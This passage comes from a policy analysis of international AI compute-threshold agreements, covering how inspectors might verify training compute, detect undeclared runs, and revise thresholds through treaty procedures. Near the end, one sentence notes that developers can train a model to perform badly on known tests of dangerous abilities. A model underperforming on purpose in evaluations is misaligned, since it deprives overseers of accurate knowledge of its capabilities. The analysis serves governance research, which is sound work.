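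Repeated work also makes the count ambiguous. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again during the backward pass. The usual formula counts 6 FLOP per parameter per token, but chips that repeat the whole forward pass perform 8. A run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP by the formula would then take about 1.07 × 10^26 operations on the hardware, so it would fall below a 10^26 threshold by the formula but above it by the hardware count. Chips also repeat work when a breakdown forces the developer to go back to the last saved copy of the model.

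As a separate check, an inspector could in principle estimate the number of operations from electricity use, by multiplying the energy the chips used by the operations they perform per unit of energy. But that ratio varies with the number format, the amount of data the chips move and the cooling. A few ordinary meters can measure a whole data centre, but their readings include cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip would be more accurate but could mean altering thousands of servers. Power data is therefore better for confirming that chips were running than for estimating how many operations they performed.

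The most direct check is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records the data used between them. The inspector then reruns the training for a few of those intervals to see whether the results match the saved copies. This requires access to the developer's code and data on computers that both states trust. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call such computers "a tall order".

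### Looking for runs that nobody declared

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because several sites can train one model together and few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. A register could record each chip's serial number, owner and location, and the seller's records would provide a check on the owner's. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require states to update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

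A register of AI chips started now would have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for, yet fewer than 30,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days. TSMC's records would also leave out chips that China makes itself, so China would have to open its own factories' records.

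Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and has cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all those below. Electricity records can point to other possible sites, but factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power.

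None of this shows an inspector whether a data centre is training a model. In April 2026 Ansari noted that no published study had measured how often power monitoring would raise false alarms about training. That October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) provided a first estimate from simulated data. Chips in a large training run alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The researchers' software follows this rhythm even as its speed changes. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the software detected at least 96% of runs that nobody tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

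Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Over a day of monitoring, they still detected at least 87% of runs that used the most effective method. In small experiments, a developer using that method needed roughly two to four times as much compute to get the same result. They haven't tried the software on a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms.

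Most training is legal and too small to report, so an inspector who detects training must also know how many chips took part and for how long. A site with 5,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, so inspectors could largely ignore such sites unless several were linked. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

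People may notice undeclared AI work that instruments miss. Large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, and staff at chip suppliers, builders and electricity companies could also notice an undeclared site. Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees regularly visit an office controlled by the inspectors. Each visit would last the same time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Employees could also check their own project's declaration. This needs no new technology, but a government could restrict knowledge of a secret run to a few loyal people.

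### What is ready now and what it exposes

The table combines assessments from surveys by Baker and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Ansari. The last column shows what a state would reveal if it added no special protection.

| Method | What it checks | Readiness | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Declared figures and omissions by cloud customers | Available now | Customers' computing time |
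| Satellite images | Hidden sites | Available now for large sites | Location and approximate size |
| Site inspections | Declared figures and omissions | Could start now | Chip numbers, types and layout |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Declared figures and omissions | Could start soon | Whatever staff know |
| Chip register | Omissions | Needs engineering but no new science | Size, origin and location of chip stocks |
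| Power meters | Running time and signs of training | Meters exist; training detection is at the research stage | When and how hard a site is working |
| Rerunning part of the training | Declared figures | Needs research | Code and data |
| Monitoring built into chips | Declared figures and omissions | Needs years of development | Potentially everything the chips do |

Ansari concludes that the methods most useful for a treaty are the least mature. H100 chips already contain counters for operations, but the counters were designed for finding faults, not for resisting tampering by the owner. Ansari cites an estimate that secure monitoring inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough data centres to have chips with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of add-on device for existing chips in less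 than two years.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful than Ansari about the near term because inspectors with physical access can replace much of the missing technology. States could begin checking soon if they accepted more intrusion, or wait for monitoring devices that reveal less. But if such a device were built into an American chip, Chinese officials would have reason to fear that it also sent information to Washington or could switch the chip off. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet the equipment, and that any feature that could also enforce the rules should need approval from several parties.

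### How the number changes the task

MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. This assumes 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which gives about 10^15 useful operations per second from each chip. Scher and colleagues call these settings "realistic but optimistic". With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, the same chips would need almost five years. MIRI's figure is the right one for an inspector to use because a violator might run its chips efficiently.

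The next table applies both assumptions to a run that lasts 100 days. The lower number of chips in each range uses MIRI's settings.

| Training compute | H100s needed | Power | How visible the site is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 120–290 | 0.1–0.3 MW | Little to distinguish it from outside |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,200–2,900 | 1–3 MW | Looks like many ordinary buildings |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12,000–29,000 | 12–29 MW | Usually visible, unless the state hides it |
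| 10^27 FLOP | 120,000–290,000 | 120–290 MW | Very hard to hide |

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is much easier to check than the EU's 10^25, but only if developers train quickly. A year-long run could reach 10^26 FLOP with about 3,200 to 7,900 chips, which is below the level at which satellites work well. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that a state might be able to hide a site with 10,000 chips or more, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Newer chips make sites harder to detect because they do the same work in a smaller building.

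The threshold's level matters less for checking declared figures and registered chips than for finding hidden sites, because inspectors already know where to look for the declared figures and chips. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the threshold falls. States that wanted reports at 10^25 could still ask for them, but they would rely more on chip records and people than on satellites.

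### The 150-kiloton dispute

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), a member of the Soviet delegation recalls that the negotiators left the figure to their leaders, and that he had expected 100, 200 or 300 kilotons.

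Neither country ratified the treaty for many years, but in 1976 each announced that it would keep to the limit, according to a treaty history from FAS, the Federation of American Scientists. The United States had to estimate the size of Soviet tests from the seismic waves that reached its instruments. Roughly,

seismic magnitude = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(yield),

where yield is the explosive force and *a* and *b* depend partly on the rock. American scientists knew the relationship well for their own test site in Nevada. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, explain that officials failed to allow properly for the different geology of the Soviet sites, overestimated the yields and wrongly accused the Soviet Union of cheating. As an illustration, suppose *b* is 0.8 and the rock adds 0.3 to the magnitude. A legal test of 150 kilotons would then look like one of about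 356.

The Reagan administration rejected the treaty because of concerns about verification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. But some of the argument was about whether to restrict testing at all. Van der Vink and Paine, in *Science & Global Security*, accuse opponents of a test ban of misrepresenting the uncertainty in the measurements and presenting it as a fatal flaw. A government that wanted to leave an AI agreement could use an error in estimating utilisation in the same way.

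The two countries made progress by measuring the same explosions. Their weapons scientists met in Geneva in 1987, and in 1988 the governments agreed to hold one test in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan, with both sides measuring the yields on site (the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*). They completed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December, 16 years after they signed it.

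Under the new rules, inspectors could take the extra measurements on tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, a third of the 150-kiloton limit. An AI agreement with a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP could similarly let inspectors check some runs from about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

States could also copy the joint experiment. Each would train a model of known size at one of its own sites while the other measured the power and chip-hours. Both would then compare their estimates with the true amount of compute used. The models could be small and of no commercial value, so neither side would need to reveal its best methods. But a small run would be a better test of the instruments than of the assumptions about utilisation, because utilisation can change with the size of the cluster.

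### How much checking a reporting duty needs

A ban needs stricter checks than a reporting agreement because a single secret run could produce the model the ban was meant to prevent. If, for example, inspectors have a 20% chance of discovering any one undeclared run, a state that needs only one has an 80% chance of keeping it secret. If the state hides eight runs over several years, the chance that all of them stay secret is 0.8^8, or about 17%. This assumes that the chances are independent, which they wouldn't be if the state used the same undiscovered site each time. Even so, a reporting agreement can tolerate a few missed runs, since the main harm is lost information and a later discovery still reveals what the state had been doing.

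A reporting duty is harder to check than a strict ban in one respect, because developers may train as much as they like. Inspectors have to work out which of many legal runs belong to the same model and whether together they pass the threshold. Under a ban, they could treat any large training run as a violation and have unverified chips switched off.

Checking a report can also reveal more than the report itself. A notice with only "above 10^26 FLOP" on it doesn't disclose the number of chips, but an inspector has to count them to confirm it. To limit what is revealed, the inspector could examine the details on site and tell the other governments only whether they match the declaration. Baker and colleagues point to the IAEA's practice of reading monitoring devices on site under the owner's supervision. A government would be more likely to accept this for a few very large sites than for every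 cluster of more than 16 chips, as the MIRI treaty would require.

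## How could the number be changed after it is agreed?

States that agree on a reporting threshold will need a way to revise it, because a fixed number of operations goes out of date. Developers use more compute each year, so more models exceed the threshold. They also need less and less compute to reach a given level of capability, so capable models fall below it.

### Two trends that call for opposite corrections

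If a quantity grows by a factor of *g* each year, then

years to grow tenfold = 1 ÷ log₁₀(*g*).

The same formula shows how long a quantity takes to fall tenfold if it shrinks by a factor of *g* each year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it rises tenfold in about 1.4 years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as MIRI assumed in its first calculation, it falls tenfold in about 2.1 years.

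Suppose states agree on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and revise it after three years. To keep covering only the largest training runs, they would have to multiply it by 125, to 1.25 × 10^28. To keep covering models as capable as those that took 10^26 FLOP at the start, they would have to divide it by 27, to about 3.7 × 10^24. These two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so states have to agree on what the threshold is for before they choose how to revise it.

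If states leave the threshold unchanged, the number of reports will grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median projection of 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 47 a year later. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, although its 2030 figure ranges from 61 if investment stalls to 528 if it booms. Epoch AI counts a model and all its post-trained versions as one, so an authority that wanted a notice for each version would receive more.

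### How certain the rates are

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fourfold to sixfold a year (90% range), a rate at which it rises tenfold in 1.3 to 1.7 years. That rate may not last, because part of the growth has come from training runs getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, and developers may reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold yearly growth would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

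Chip supply could slow the growth of training compute further. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. The top developers have increased their compute faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but they could lose this source of growth within a few years, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If training compute also grew 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold rise would take two and a half years.

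Estimates of efficiency gains vary much more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year from the falling price of using open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. That price is indirect evidence about training. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reached each capability level with the least training compute.

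| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed for a given capability | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, low end | 2-fold | 3.3 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1 year |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50-fold | 7 months |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months |

Ho blames the spread mainly on poor data. Developers often don't publish their training compute, and models soon score so highly on each benchmark that researchers can't use it to track a long-term trend. The gains may also depend on scale. In one set of experiments, moving from an older design to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A rate measured on small models may therefore be wrong for large ones.

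Some of the gain comes from distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its parent's capabilities and used about 3% of the compute. A distilled model can't exist until its parent has been trained, so under a reporting agreement other states would often have received notice of the parent first. If compute requirements fell threefold a year, a run below 10^26 FLOP could produce a capability that first appeared at 5 × 10^26 FLOP after about 18 months. At tenfold a year it would take about eight months, and at sixtyfold less than five.

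### Reinforcement learning and inference

OpenAI increased its pre-training compute about a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, but according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, leading developers have since turned to reinforcement learning on top of a pre-trained model. Total training compute can even fall for a time. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. If states counted only pre-training compute toward the threshold, the number of reports could level off while models kept improving.

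Reasoning models show how quickly a threshold can become outdated. On three science and mathematics benchmarks, they performed as well as ordinary models trained with ten times as much compute, according to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. Efficiency gains of threefold a year would have taken about two years to produce the same improvement.

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, calculates that developers typically need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. He concludes that most further progress of this kind will come from letting models reason for longer in use, and a training threshold doesn't count that computation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the data on reinforcement learning are limited and that developers have probably made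 it more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models.

A procedure that can revise only the number is too narrow, because states might also need to change what they count. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference that serves customers from inference that developers use in training, for instance to generate answers for a model to learn from. Ord expects growth in customer inference to weaken training thresholds, and finds the effects of inference in training harder to predict. States could count inference in training if their definition covered it. A harder problem, which *The Inference Gap* also warns about, is heavy inference by models trained below the threshold. Lowering the number would catch only some of these models.

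### What happens when one state objects

The table compares six ways to revise a number. Only the AI Act's procedure already applies to a compute threshold.

| Rule | Example | Effect of one state's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Annual consensus | Wassenaar Arrangement | The old number stays |
| Delegated act | EU AI Act | None, unless enough other governments or the European Parliament also object |
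| Qualified majority | Montreal Protocol adjustments | The majority can outvote the state and bind it |
| Technical body | International Civil Aviation Organization | The new rule takes effect, but the state can declare that it won't follow it |
| Automatic formula | A fixed yearly change | None, because nobody votes |
| Sunset clause | A five-year term | The number lapses |

When the Commission amends the AI Act's threshold by delegated act, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The Council needs a qualified majority to object, so one government can't stop the Commission. Ansari points out that the Act contains no formula for updating the threshold, and that Erben and colleagues had recommended raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. The revoked US order gave a similar power to the Secretary of Commerce, who could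 update the number "as needed on a regular basis". Both arrangements rely on an executive that already has authority over the developers, and the United States and China have no such body in common.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a better model for sovereign states. Its members can make "adjustments" to the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of the members voting can decide, if they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. The decision binds every member without ratification, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

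The Montreal Protocol originally required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main group of ozone-damaging chemicals. In 1990 members agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They have made their adjustments by consensus, although the possibility of a vote probably discouraged holding out. Each tightening also became cheaper as companies developed substitutes for CFCs. AI negotiators would lack similar help, because developers have no substitute for keeping their next models secret.

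For AI, states could require approval by two-thirds of the members, including both the United States and China. In a group of Wassenaar's size, this would reduce the number of states that could veto a change alone from 42 to two. States could also copy the distinction between adjustments and amendments by voting on the number and requiring ratification for a new counting method. But counting synthetic data can bring in as many models as lowering the number would, so governments would argue about which procedure applied.

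A technical body could change the number faster than a conference could. At the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, experts draft safety standards and a council of elected member states adopts them by a two-thirds vote. A standard takes effect unless a majority of all member states disapprove, and a state that won't follow it must declare how its own rules differ. Council members can lose their seats, as Russia did in 2022 when it failed to win re-election. The United States and China are unlikely to let a body set their reporting duties if other states could remove them from it. They might accept one if they had permanent seats and its power were narrowly limited, for example to one change a year, by no more than a factor of three, within the range of 10^25 to 10^27 operations.

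The Chemical Weapons Convention takes a middle course for technical changes to its lists of chemicals. If its executive council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a member objects, the proposal goes to the full conference, which can vote if it can't reach consensus. In 2019 members used the convention's procedures to add Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1, a year after Britain accused Russia of using one in Salisbury. Russia and the United States both supported additions to the list, so rivals can update a technical list even during a bitter dispute about the weapons it covers.

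If governments agree on an automatic formula, they only have to bargain once. They could divide the number by three every January, or define it in "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency, but adds that researchers have no agreed way to calculate effective compute. A fixed schedule avoids arguments about data, but its errors compound. If the members assumed that the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, and it actually fell tenfold, their number would be 37 times too high after three years.

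A sunset clause makes governments return to the subject, but it also lets a single objection to renewal end the duty to report. A review date is a milder option. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey of US federal agencies in which officials were more likely to review a rule when the law set a clear interval for doing so, though they could still decide to change nothing.

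### Who gains from the default

If changes require consensus, any state can block a move to a lower or higher number. If the states can't agree, the number may stay the same, change on a schedule or expire, depending on the default rule.

Two imaginary states have agreed on a threshold of 10^26, but state X would prefer 10^25.5 and state Y 10^26.5. X vetoes any increase and Y any reduction, so the number can't change. Political scientists call the span between the two preferences a gridlock interval. If better algorithms then lead both states to lower their preferred numbers by a factor of three each year, Y will still prefer something above 10^26 for about the first year and will block every reduction during that time.

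After 2.1 years X prefers 10^24.5 and Y prefers 10^25.5, so both would welcome a cut from the current 10^26. But if Y judges each number by how many powers of ten it is from its own preference, it will accept nothing below 10^25, which is as far below that preference as 10^26 is above it. X has waited a year for any movement and still can't get the number it wants. If the treaty had automatically divided the threshold by three each year, the number would have stayed midway between the two preferences throughout, and Y could not have blocked the cuts.

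A fixed threshold favours a state whose developers get strong results from smaller training runs, because their models stay below it while a rival's larger ones must be reported. Chinese developers may be in this position, since their benchmark scores are close to American ones. A threshold that rose with the largest runs would protect China's secrecy even more if those runs were American, because Chinese developers would be the first to stop reporting. A sunset clause would favour whichever state minds least if reporting ends.

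Negotiators can soften this by choosing the default deliberately. For example, if members failed to renew the threshold, it could move to a fallback number agreed at the start instead of disappearing. They could also start with a low number, to leave a safety margin for later gains in efficiency, and raise it by consensus if it covered too many harmless models. Past computer limits only moved upwards, so governments have much more practice at raising a limit than at lowering one.

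### A line that follows the largest run

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* examines thresholds that move with the frontier. For example, a regulator could look up the largest training run every three months and require reports on any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. The median forecast is that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. Raising the threshold to about a third of the largest run would reduce that to 6 to 8. The regulator could plan its staffing around such figures, which it can't do with a fixed threshold.

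Rivals would find it harder to accept a rule that sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest run. Somebody would have to know that run's exact size, which reveals more than a notice that a run has passed 10^26. Even if a secretariat published only the threshold, anyone could multiply it by ten to learn the size of the leader's biggest run. The secretariat could hide the exact size by moving the threshold only in tenfold steps.

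If the threshold were set at a tenth of the largest training run, one country could also change everyone's reporting duties. With the largest run at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and a Chinese model trained with 3 × 10^26 would have to be reported. If an American company then trained a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 and similar Chinese models would no longer have to be reported, although they would be just as capable as before. A rule that covered the world's ten largest runs would have the same drawbacks, and developers would not know before training whether their runs would be among the ten.

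### Adding tests or costs

Capability tests measure more directly what governments worry about, but they are a poor trigger for reporting between rival states. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists several reasons. Evaluators have no standard method, so they can reach different conclusions about the same model. Developers can train a model to do badly on a known test of dangerous abilities. Proving that a model lacks an ability is also much harder than showing that it has one. To check a rival's results, a state would need to use the rival's best model, and developers are reluctant to give such access even to outside evaluators doing ordinary commercial work in peacetime.

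If states had to report only models that exceeded the compute threshold and also did well on a test, a government could avoid reporting by producing a low score. If meeting either criterion required a report, the agreement would also cover capable small models, but each state would have to test many more models and the others would have to trust the results. Rivals could more easily agree to base reporting on compute alone and exchange test results once they had agreed on a testing method.

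Adding a minimum cost to the threshold would partly update it automatically, because a fixed sum buys more compute as chips improve. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute also cost more than $100 million. AI chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI, so the compute that $100 million buys would rise tenfold in roughly 5.8 years. The compute used in frontier training is growing much faster, so the number of reports would still increase.

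Costs are also hard to compare across borders. A state laboratory may pay nothing for electricity, and a Chinese company that buys smuggled chips at twice the normal price would reach $100 million with about half the compute of an American one. A test based on the developer's revenue would miss state laboratories. A domestic regulator can demand the accounts and correct for such differences, but a rival government would have to accept figures it could not audit.
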